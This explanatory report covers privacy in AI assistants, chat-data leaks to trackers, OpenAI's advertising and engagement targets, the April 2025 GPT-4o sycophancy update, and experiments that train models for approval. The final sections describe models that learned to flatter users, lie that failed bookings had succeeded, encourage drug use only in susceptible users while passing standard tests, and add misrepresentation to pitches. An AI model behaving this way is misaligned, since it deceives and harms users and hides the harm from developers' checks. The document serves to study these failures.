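The pursuit of revenue can also weaken a company's supervision of outside companies that use its data. Facebook drew criticism in 2018 because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained personal information on about 50 million of its users. The FTC (2019) majority wrote that Facebook had let financial considerations affect how it enforced its rules against such companies. Stricter oversight would have reduced the harm from outside companies' use of the data without changing how much data Facebook itself collected.

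## Privacy in AI assistants: policy reviews and tracking audits

People tell an assistant things they would not post on a social network or type into a search engine. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of a person who has had headaches and nausea for three weeks. A search query would reveal the topic, but in a chat the same person also describes how long the symptoms have lasted and how frightened they are.

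### Why assistants collect conversations

Developers use conversations for training because real chats show what people ask and where the answers fail. They can also include users' ratings in the reward signal, as Meta did with the hearts in its assistant.

An assistant with memory keeps facts from earlier chats and uses them in later ones. Its answers become more useful because users don't have to explain their job or illness again. Memory also gives users a reason to come back rather than switch to a rival that lacks this information. It can therefore raise retention even if the developers only wanted better answers. According to the IAPP article, memory is likely to become a privacy problem of its own as assistants build up months or years of medical and professional detail.

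The third use is advertising, since a conversation often shows what someone is about to buy. A company can disclose the chat, or facts taken from it, to an advertiser, or it can keep the chat and choose the advertisement itself. A promise never to sell data to advertisers rules out only the first practice.

An advertiser can infer what someone discussed with an AI assistant without seeing the chat. Suppose a law firm pays to advertise in conversations about divorce, and the assistant's owner tells it only how many people saw and clicked the advertisement. The firm can still infer that anyone who arrives through that advertisement has been asking about divorce, and if the visitor fills in a contact form, it also learns their name.

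### What developers' policies allow

In 2025 a Stanford team led by Jennifer King reviewed the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic had only just changed its position that August, when it began asking users of Claude's consumer plans whether it could train on their chats, with the setting on by default.

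In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its other apps. Someone who had chatted about hiking might see hiking groups and advertisements for boots. People could opt out only by not using the assistant. Meta excluded subjects such as health, religion and politics, and at first left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Because the chats also help rank the feed, they serve Meta's engagement target as well as its advertising revenue.

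*Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing* (Rijo, 2026) describes how seven academics reviewed 788 privacy settings and actions in 30 AI products from 18 companies. Only 14 of the 29 products to which the question applied had a documented way to stop the sale or sharing of data for advertising, and only six of the 30 let users block human review.

The academics also looked at agents, which are assistants that act for a user by dealing with websites and other software. The two main protocols that agents use to exchange information had no field for a privacy preference, so an agent told not to share a user's data had no standard way to pass that instruction to the next agent. The team built eight prototypes that do pass it on, which suggests the obstacle is not mainly technical. They start from the view that companies should collect as little data as possible unless users give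 informed consent, so their list of missing controls is partly an argument about what the law should require.

A policy review shows what a company permits itself to do and which choices it offers users, but not how often the company does those things. A missing opt-out does not prove that a product shares data. Reviews also go out of date quickly. OpenAI added a notice about outside trackers to its policy on 15 August 2026, and by the end of that month its European policy covered advertising too.

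### How chat titles reach trackers

A traffic audit records what a website or app sends and who receives it. Most of the data auditors have found is sent through trackers, which are pieces of another company's code that report on a site's visitors. Trackers commonly send the address and title of each page. On a news site the title is a public headline, but on a chatbot's page it is often the assistant's summary of the user's question, written to label the chat.

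*Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), an audit of 42 chat platforms by researchers at Stony Brook University, found that 21 leaked chat titles to trackers and nine leaked users' exact words. Seventeen of the 42 were specialised services for health, law or education. The researchers followed the trackers' code as it ran in the browser and found that it was collecting page descriptions, as it does on any website, and picked up the conversations inadvertently.

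A company can therefore leak chats without anyone deciding to sell them. It usually installs the tracker to count visitors or to learn which advertisements bring in new customers.

### The IMDEA audit of nine chatbots

Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, examined ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok, Perplexity, DeepSeek and Le Chat, the assistant from the French company Mistral. Most of the team work at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, sets out their method:

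1. In Spain in May 2026, the team asked each assistant health questions of the kind a person with a medical condition might ask.
2. They recorded the traffic from the Chrome browser and from an Android phone.
3. They repeated the test with the cookie banner ignored, rejected and accepted, as a guest and with free and paid accounts, and with the chat shared or unshared.
4. One of them sorted the receiving domains by hand into advertising, tracking and other services.

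The audit analysed each combination once because pilot runs had given the same result every time. It could have missed a tracker that a company turns on only in other countries or for a random group of users.

All nine assistants contacted at least one advertising or tracking service. The team traced 124 outside domains to 44 organisations and classed 34 of these as advertising and tracking services. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps also sent something from the conversation.

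The most common item was the chat's link, which five websites sent. Three sent the chat's title, and Zahn's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* identifies these sites as Grok, Gemini and Le Chat. Grok titled one test conversation "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms", which reveals about as much as the question did. When a user shared a Grok chat, the shared page also sent a screenshot and the latest prompt to advertising companies. Perplexity's Android app sent guests' typed text to Wingify, which runs A/B tests for other businesses.

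These items were often sent with something that identified the user, such as an advertising cookie or a hashed email address. Hashing turns an address into a code that is hard to reverse. But KIberblick's *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (2026) points out that an advertising platform that already has the address can compute the same code and look for a match. The platform can then add a chat title to its profile of that person.

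Grok's chat links were public by default, so a company whose tracker received one could have read the whole conversation. The researchers planted test links in Grok conversations, and visitors from 14 countries opened them 70 times. These visits do not show that Meta or TikTok opened the links, and the researchers have no evidence that the companies receiving the data read any conversations. The researchers told xAI, Grok's developer, about the problem in April 2026. xAI had not replied by the time of the paper, and Grok's chat links were still public on 10 September.

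The blogger ndurner objected in *LeakyLM* that the team's first results, published in May, showed leaked metadata for ChatGPT and Claude rather than leaked conversations. The objection is fair, because only the owner can open a link to an unshared chat on those services. It applies less well to chat titles, which are technically metadata but summarise what the user asked.

### What rejecting cookies stopped

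Rejecting cookies helped at some services, but KIberblick reports that trackers at four of the nine kept collecting data after a refusal, and that three of the five websites that sent chat links did so without consent. Paying for a subscription made no clear difference.

Rijo's article gives a more alarming figure of 80.8% for third-party services that stayed active after rejection. This matches 21 of the 26 advertising and tracking services that the team found on the websites. The figure counts services regardless of what data they receive, so it does not mean that four-fifths of the conversation data was still shared. The 26 also include OneTrust, which supplies cookie banners and has to run for a user to refuse anything.

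The table gives the paper's results for four websites, as MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026) reports them.

| Assistant | What it sent with cookies accepted | After rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Chat link and title to Meta, TikTok, X and Google | Stopped, for the user's own chats |
| Claude | Chat ID to Datadog, link and email address to Intercom, page activity to 11 advertising platforms | Only the data to Intercom continued |
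| Perplexity | Chat link and email address to Datadog | Continued |
| Le Chat | Chat link, title and email address to Intercom | Users had no option to reject |

Earlier in the year, the team found that Grok contacted Google Analytics regardless of the user's choice. The later results differ on this one point, possibly because Grok changed in between.

### Advertising trackers and ordinary analytics

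In the table, rejection stopped Grok and Claude from sending data to advertising platforms. The data they still sent went to companies that help run the site, such as Datadog, which monitors its performance, and Intercom, which runs its help window. A user may still object to a help-desk company receiving their email address and a log of the chats they open, but the risk differs from that of sending the data to Meta or TikTok, which can use it to choose which advertisements the person sees.

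An assistant's developer can use advertising trackers such as Meta's pixel to learn which advertisements led to sign-ups, just as online shops use the pixel to track purchases. The target in that case is user growth, and the trackers do not show that the company sells chats. The same target could explain why Claude's website sends data to 11 platforms, although the audit cannot confirm it.

The researchers also could not see part of that transfer. The browser sends data to a domain that belongs to Anthropic, Claude's developer, and Anthropic's servers forward it. An ad blocker cannot stop the forwarding, and MacSouverain notes that nobody outside Anthropic can measure what the servers pass on.

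This difficulty is greater for companies that own both an assistant and an advertising business. Oliveira and colleagues counted a Google advertising or analytics service as a third party even when Gemini contacted it. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), an audit of 20 chatbots by researchers at the University of California, Davis, put services owned by the assistant's parent company in a separate group, and found that Gemini and Meta AI contacted no services outside that group. The two audits can therefore describe the same traffic differently.

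Both ways of counting are reasonable, but neither is very informative about Meta. Meta can move a chat from Meta AI to its advertising system without sending anything to another company, so finding no traffic to other companies is weak evidence of how it uses the chat. Meta's own October 2025 announcement is better evidence of that.

The Davis team typed the prompt "pregnancy test near me" into each chatbot's website. PPC Land's *Your AI chatbot may be sharing your prompts with ad networks* reports that 17 of the 20 chatbots shared data with at least one third party. One of them, the image generator SeaArt, contacted 13 advertising companies in one session. Copilot and three others used Microsoft Clarity, a tool for analysing how visitors behave on a page. Microsoft owns Copilot, so Clarity is a third-party tool only for the other three.

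### OpenAI's advertising commitments

OpenAI is the clearest case of an assistant's owner building an advertising business from scratch. On 16 January 2026, before ChatGPT carried any advertisements, the company published five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI said advertising would support its mission of wider access to AI and would not influence ChatGPT's answers. It would keep conversations private from advertisers, never sell them users' data, and let users turn off personalisation. In the last principle, OpenAI wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and added that it put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

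It planned to show advertisements based on the current conversation to adults in the United States on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. It would not show them near discussions of subjects such as health or politics.

The test began on 9 February. According to OpenAI's announcement, *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (Thai for "Testing ads in ChatGPT", 2026), the company also matched advertisements to users' past chats and earlier responses to advertisements. Advertisers received only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. Free users could turn advertisements off if they accepted fewer messages a day. Like Meta's "pay or consent", this required users to give something up to avoid advertisements.

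The February announcement repeated the promises about answers, privacy and control, but not the sentence about time spent. Under the same heading, "Long-term value", it explained how advertisements can help people deciding what to buy. OpenAI also wrote that the test put its January principles into practice, so leaving out the sentence did not withdraw it.

### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI extended the advertising test to other countries from March, and its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on 31 August that advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. With more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week, that is less than a dollar a year per user.

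The data behind the advertisements grew too. KIberblick's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026) sets out the versions of the free and Go plans in OpenAI's European privacy policy:

| Version | Data that OpenAI uses to choose advertisements | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised advertisements | Past chats, account details, use of ChatGPT, responses to advertisements, device | Consent |
| Generic advertisements | Current chat, location, time of day, type of device | Legitimate interests |
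| No advertisements | None, but the plan has "additional restrictions" | Not described |

Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported that OpenAI does not use past chats to choose advertisements, but this is true only of generic advertisements. For these, OpenAI relies on a legal basis that EU courts have rejected for Meta's behavioural advertising. Choosing an advertisement from the current chat uses much less data, however, so courts would not necessarily reject it here.

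The European policy also allows OpenAI to receive information from advertisers, including what people have bought. OpenAI has a pixel for this, similar to Meta's. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Could Be Tracked Across Websites Through OpenAI's New Ad Cookie* (2026) reports an investigation that found the pixel can send OpenAI a cookie from advertisers' websites, along with a record of what the visitor did there. The cookie appears designed to connect that activity to a ChatGPT account, but the investigator did not observe the final match, which would happen on OpenAI's servers. In *You installed OpenAI's tracker yourself*, the developer Schipper (2026) adds that the browser sends the cookie as soon as the pixel's code loads, before the pixel's own consent setting can stop it.

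Advertisers can also upload lists of people to target. Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, found that businesses can target ChatGPT users by email address, phone number or Android advertising identifier. Twitter had used phone numbers given for account security for the same kind of matching. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that a list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can target them, and that advertisers cannot see who matched. The minimum makes it hard to single out one person, which fits OpenAI's February promise to prevent narrow targeting.

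None of this clearly breaks the January principles, because the data moves from advertisers to OpenAI, and OpenAI has not ruled out collecting data about users from elsewhere. But in January the company described advertisements that suited the current conversation. By October it could recognise an advertiser's existing customers, and it had built much of what it would need to learn what they buy on other websites. Meta's advertising business has long relied on both kinds of data.

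The promise about time spent is harder to check than the promises about privacy. An auditor can look for chats in the traffic to advertisers, but the measures OpenAI uses to decide which version of ChatGPT to release to everyone do not appear in privacy policies or traffic records. The promise also covers only time, so a company could keep it and still aim for more messages, daily visits or clicks on advertisements. Because the advertisements appear below answers, OpenAI earns more when people ask more questions, whether or not any team has a target for time.

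When OpenAI expanded the test in March, it cited three results: advertisements had not affected its measures of users' trust, few people were dismissing them, and they were becoming more relevant. It published no figures for these results. It did not cite time spent, but it also did not say what else it had measured.

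## How OpenAI used approval and return rates for ChatGPT

OpenAI publishes little about how it chooses between versions of ChatGPT. The fullest evidence concerns an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more flattering. OpenAI gave its own account on 2 May. In November, the New York Times published a longer one, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

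### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

For each update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's engineers often tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them in one model. In April the changes included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The two accounts together give this sequence:

1. Engineers made many versions of the model and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety.
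2. OpenAI tried these on a small number of users in A/B tests. Its usual measures in such tests are thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. A version that staff called HH did best.
3. Expert testers tried the model by hand, and some of them thought its behaviour felt slightly off.
4. OpenAI released HH to everyone on 24 and 25 April.
5. Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".
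6. Late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI found that, besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of its launch tests measured it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

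### How a new reward can weaken an old one

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. It has not published what that signal measured or how much weight each reward had, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward based on thumbs gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has a weight of *w*, the totals are

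**frank answer = 0.8 + 0.5w**

**flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.9w**

The frank answer scores higher overall when *w* is below 0.5. Above 0.5, training favours the flattering answer, even though the frank one's primary reward is still 0.2 higher.

Changes that pass tests individually can also fail when combined. Suppose the frank answer starts 0.20 ahead, and the new ratings, the memory and the fresher data each shift the balance by 0.08 towards flattery. The frank answer still leads by 0.12 after one change and by 0.04 after two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.04. OpenAI's engineers had likewise found each change beneficial when they looked at it individually.

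The ratings contain useful information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can only mark down mistakes they notice, and they are unlikely to notice one when ChatGPT agrees with their own mistaken opinion.

### The choice of HH

OpenAI also chose HH from several candidates, and the measures it used to choose acted as a second target. According to four employees, users in the A/B tests preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. If flattery brings people back, choosing the version with the best return rate will favour flattery even when no training reward is based on approval. Removing the thumbs ratings from training would therefore have left the pressure from this selection in place.

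Only the expert testers' check suggested a problem with the model. OpenAI released it anyway "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and a week later called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good.

Some of this story comes from people whom the New York Times did not name.

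| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI added a thumbs reward, had good A/B results and overrode its testers' doubts | OpenAI, in its published account |
| OpenAI arranged in early 2023 to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use | Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, in an interview |
| Users in the tests were more likely to return to HH daily | Four unnamed employees |
| The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off | One unnamed member of the team |
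| That team set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy | Three unnamed employees |

The claim about daily return, the most important one here, is credible because OpenAI lists patterns of use among its A/B measures. But the company has released no data from the tests, so outsiders don't know how long the tests ran or how much HH raised daily return.

Even a large A/B test can miss a harm that falls on few people. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This does not mean that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. In a test that gave a new version to 100,000 people, about 70 would be in this group. If the new version made all 70 worse and half of them stopped using it, the return rate would fall by only 0.035 percentage points. If they used it more as they got worse, the return rate could rise.

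### What caused the flattery

The thumbs reward probably contributed, but is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI examined HH and blamed too much weight on conversations that users had liked. OpenAI's public account is more cautious, giving an "early assessment" that each of several changes may have played a part. OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a general effect.

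The version that OpenAI restored, called GG internally, is evidence that the thumbs reward was not the only cause of ChatGPT's sycophancy. GG dated from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, included it when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI says it added the thumbs reward in April, so something else must have made GG too agreeable, possibly another use of feedback. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes a broader internal shift towards relying on users' ratings, but does not date it.

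The system prompt is another possible cause. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt ChatGPT used during the update, which included an instruction to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI does not list the prompt among the causes, but it reduced the problem by changing the prompt on the Sunday night. The prompt could therefore affect the flattery, but it may not have caused it, since a new instruction can also suppress a habit that came from training.

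To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the thumbs reward and compare the two versions. It has not published such a comparison, though researchers have run controlled tests of approval training on other models.

The update also cannot explain most of the serious harm that people have linked to ChatGPT, because HH was available for less than a week before the rollback made GG the default again. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The count doesn't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

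### Time spent and return

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people left having done what they came to do. "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," it wrote. But it said it also tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to.

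Time spent is the total number of minutes someone uses a product, while a daily return rate records only whether they came back on a given day. The example of four invented users shows how much these measures can differ.

| What the user does in a week | Minutes | Days used | Result for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles a question about a rental contract | 10 | 1 | Better off |
| Prepares a tax return on a Saturday | 240 | 1 | Better off |
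| Practises Spanish for ten minutes a day | 70 | 7 | Better off |
| Spends two hours a night on a false theory that ChatGPT praises | 840 | 7 | Worse off |

Counting return visits has an advantage over counting minutes, because it gives the company no reason to prolong the tax session. But the last two users score the same on daily return rate, and both score higher than the person with the rental contract, whose problem ChatGPT solved in one visit.

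Return rate is therefore a poor measure of benefit when a need arises only once, or when people come back out of habit or dependence. Flattery also undermines the assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model that users can judge whether a visit is worth it. Someone who is told that a weak business plan is brilliant leaves satisfied and comes back, and may not learn the truth until the business fails. Return rate is a better guide for tasks where users soon find out whether an answer was right, such as fixing a program that won't run.

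OpenAI argued that its goals match its users' because people who find ChatGPT helpful will want more help and keep subscribing. This is reasonable, but some people may keep subscribing without benefiting. The company gave no measure of whether people had done what they came to do, although it said it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

### The "Code Orange" and "code red" memos

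GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. It validated users less and challenged delusional ideas, and some users complained that it was colder. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, according to four unnamed employees with access to the company's internal chat. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

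In August OpenAI had written only that it paid attention to whether users came back, but the reported goal of 5% more daily users made frequent use a target. Staff could have pursued that goal without making ChatGPT more flattering, for example through faster answers or new features. But the reported message linked weak growth to the model that OpenAI had made less agreeable for safety reasons. The same month, Altman announced that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT behave more like a friend again. Customers can now choose its personality.

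In early December, Altman declared a "code red" because of competition from Google. His memo to staff asked for improvements to ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Schechner and colleagues later reported in the Wall Street Journal that he also wanted "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback from users, as opposed to professionals' evaluations of the answers. They report that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of using these signals and could now benefit from them, because they had significantly increased daily active users, as measured on the company's internal dashboards.

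Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* reports that Altman also wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard that scores models by which of two answers users prefer. This goal, too, is based on approval. Tangermann concludes that OpenAI was pursuing engagement even if that meant more sycophancy. Altman's quoted words do not establish this, since "better use" of ratings could include correcting for flattery. Still, Altman wanted to get more out of user feedback seven months after OpenAI had partly blamed it for a failed update.

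### Changes in 2026

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users, or about 100,000 people, still chose it every day, according to Fortune (2026). Measured by daily return, these users were among the best served on ChatGPT. Some were deeply attached to the model, and one wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved.

OpenAI's official reason for withdrawing the model was falling use. But OpenAI officials had also said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. If so, the company decided that these users' loyalty was a bad guide to their interests. The decision also carried little commercial risk, because even if all of them had left, OpenAI would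 have lost only a thousandth of its daily users.

User growth remained a goal for most of the year. OpenAI missed a target of reaching a billion active users in early 2026, but announced in the summer that it had more than a billion (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). On 3 December its president, Greg Brockman, gave staff a different main goal, "time-discounted revenue", in a memo seen by Bloomberg (Constantin, *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, 2026). Brockman called weekly users a "proxy metric" because they "require a second step to turn into revenue". A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI still planned to increase the number of weekly users.

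Brockman also told staff to plan around six months instead of two years. Time discounting means that money counts for less the later it arrives. At a hypothetical discount rate of 50% a year, $100 that arrives in six months is worth about $82 today, and $100 that arrives in two years is worth about $44.

The new goal won't necessarily make ChatGPT more flattering, because OpenAI also earns money from businesses, which may care more about correct work than praise. The shorter planning horizon is a clearer risk, because a company that plans six months ahead may act on an early gain that later reverses, like the one in Facebook's two-year test of fewer quality checks.

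## Experiments that train language models to win approval

Researchers outside OpenAI can test the effects of approval training on models they control. They train a copy of a model to please an audience, then check whether its answers are less accurate or more harmful than the original's. The audience is usually another language model simulating users, because ratings from real people are expensive and it would be hard to justify rewarding a model for giving them dangerous advice.

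### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training. Simulated users rated its answers, the researchers trained it on those ratings, and the cycle repeated. The conversations were of four kinds:

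- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and liked answers that gave it.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed. Users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful and, if they did, enjoyed it at first.
- In political chats, users liked answers that agreed with them.

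Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had succeeded and endorsed extreme opinions. The researchers had instructed the simulated users to reward such answers, so the result shows how training on those ratings changes a model but does not measure how often real users give them.

They therefore ran the therapy chats again with only 2% of users susceptible in this way, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to use the users' background descriptions to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and advised the others normally.

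An invented example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose susceptible users score a harmful answer 1 and a sound answer 0.3, while everyone else scores the harmful answer 0 and the sound one 0.9.

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone the sound answer | 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.888 |
| Gives everyone the harmful answer | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.020 |
| Gives only susceptible users the harmful answer | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.902 |

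Targeting gets the highest score, but only by 0.014, so a developer watching the average would see a slight improvement. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also did not detect the problem, because the model trained with a user group that was 2% susceptible scored the same as the original.

The remedies helped only partly. Mixing in safety examples had little effect on the therapy chats, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking chats the model switched from lying about failed bookings to deceptively talking users out of booking.

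### Models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, replaced the thumbs-up with a contest. They trained two models with 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, on three tasks: a sales pitch for an electronics product, a campaign statement for a candidate and a social media post about a news article. The instructions told the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. Training and testing worked as follows:

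1. The model writes two messages from the same source.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 people, each of whom picks a message and gives reasons.
3. In one method, rejection fine-tuning, the model trains on the message that most of them chose. In the other, text feedback, it also learns to predict their reasons.
4. The trained model competes with the original on 1,024 new sources, and GPT-4o checks each model's messages for harmful content.

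The table gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged. The last column is the relative change from the original model to the one trained with text feedback.

| Task and harm | Model | Original | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | +40% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | +12% |
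| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% | +9% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | +27% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | +16% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% | +40% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | +189% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% | −29% |

Harm rose in nine of the table's ten rows, but most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation under rejection fine-tuning is a change from about nine pitches in 1,024 to about fifteen, which could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, only Qwen's increase in social media disinformation is clearly larger than chance would produce.

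"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o flagged any figure that did not appear in the source, such as when a post changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80. This method would flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere and miss any false claim that contained no number.

People checked 20 of GPT-4o's verdicts for each type of harm and mostly agreed with them, but 20 is too few for harms this rare. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pitches, those errors alone could account for Qwen's original rate in sales, and a check of ten harmless examples would probably miss such errors.

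### The paired figures in the abstract

In their abstract, El and Zou report each gain alongside the harm that came with it, but in two of the three tasks, the gain and harm figures come from different training runs.

| Task | Gain in the abstract | Run | Harm in the abstract | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 14.0% more misrepresentation | Llama, text feedback |
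| Elections | 4.9% | Llama, text feedback | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populism | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning |
| Social media | 7.5% | Qwen, text feedback | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more unsafe encouragement | Qwen, text feedback |

Taking all the figures from the same run makes only some of the results look milder. The Llama run that gained 4.9 in elections had 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism. In sales, the run that gained 6.3 had only 5.7% more misrepresentation.

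The gains are percentage points above an even split, not increases in sales or votes, so a gain of 6.3 means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests with the original. In the Qwen run where misrepresentation rose by 57%, the trained model won 50.08% of its contests, so the increase in misrepresentation came with almost no gain.

### A second audience and a test with people

The 20 simulated people came from a collection of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience that GPT-4o-mini played from demographic profiles, such as a 27-year-old man on a low income in a city. Misrepresentation again rose, by an average of 18%, as did populist language, by an average of 19%. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%.

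The repeat also shows how much the measurements vary. The original models had not trained on either audience, so their rates should have been about the same both times. Yet the original Llama's rate of social media disinformation was 7.78% in one set of tests and 5.86% in the other. Its apparent improvement to 5.53% after text feedback is hardly larger than that difference. Qwen's rate fairly clearly rose after text feedback, but the size of the rise is uncertain. The original Qwen scored 1.66% and 2.70%. After text feedback it reached 4.79% with both audiences, a rise of 189% from the lower score and 77% from the higher one.

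El and Zou tested one combination on real people. In 49 comparisons, 38 participants chose the trained Llama's sales pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that the simulated shoppers shared some tastes with real ones, but it does not show that people preferred the pitches with false claims. El and Zou did not run a human test for elections or social media.

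### Persuasion training with real listeners

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. An automated fact-checker assessed 466,769 of the models' claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84).

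To build a reward for persuasion, researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. A chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With a small and a large Llama model, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to copy successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not detectably change persuasion.

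Leading commercial models of the time gained less from the selection, about 0.6 points of persuasion on average. Instructing them to use plenty of facts and evidence had a larger effect. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had changed its training between the two versions without publishing how, so nobody outside the company can attribute the difference to a particular reward.

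False claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told the large Llama model to make up information, its accuracy fell by another 2.5 points but it became no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more than whether they were true, and models that made many claims tended to get more of them wrong.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a later set of experiments. The number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups of human and AI persuaders, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A reward based on listeners' reactions therefore does little to penalise false claims.

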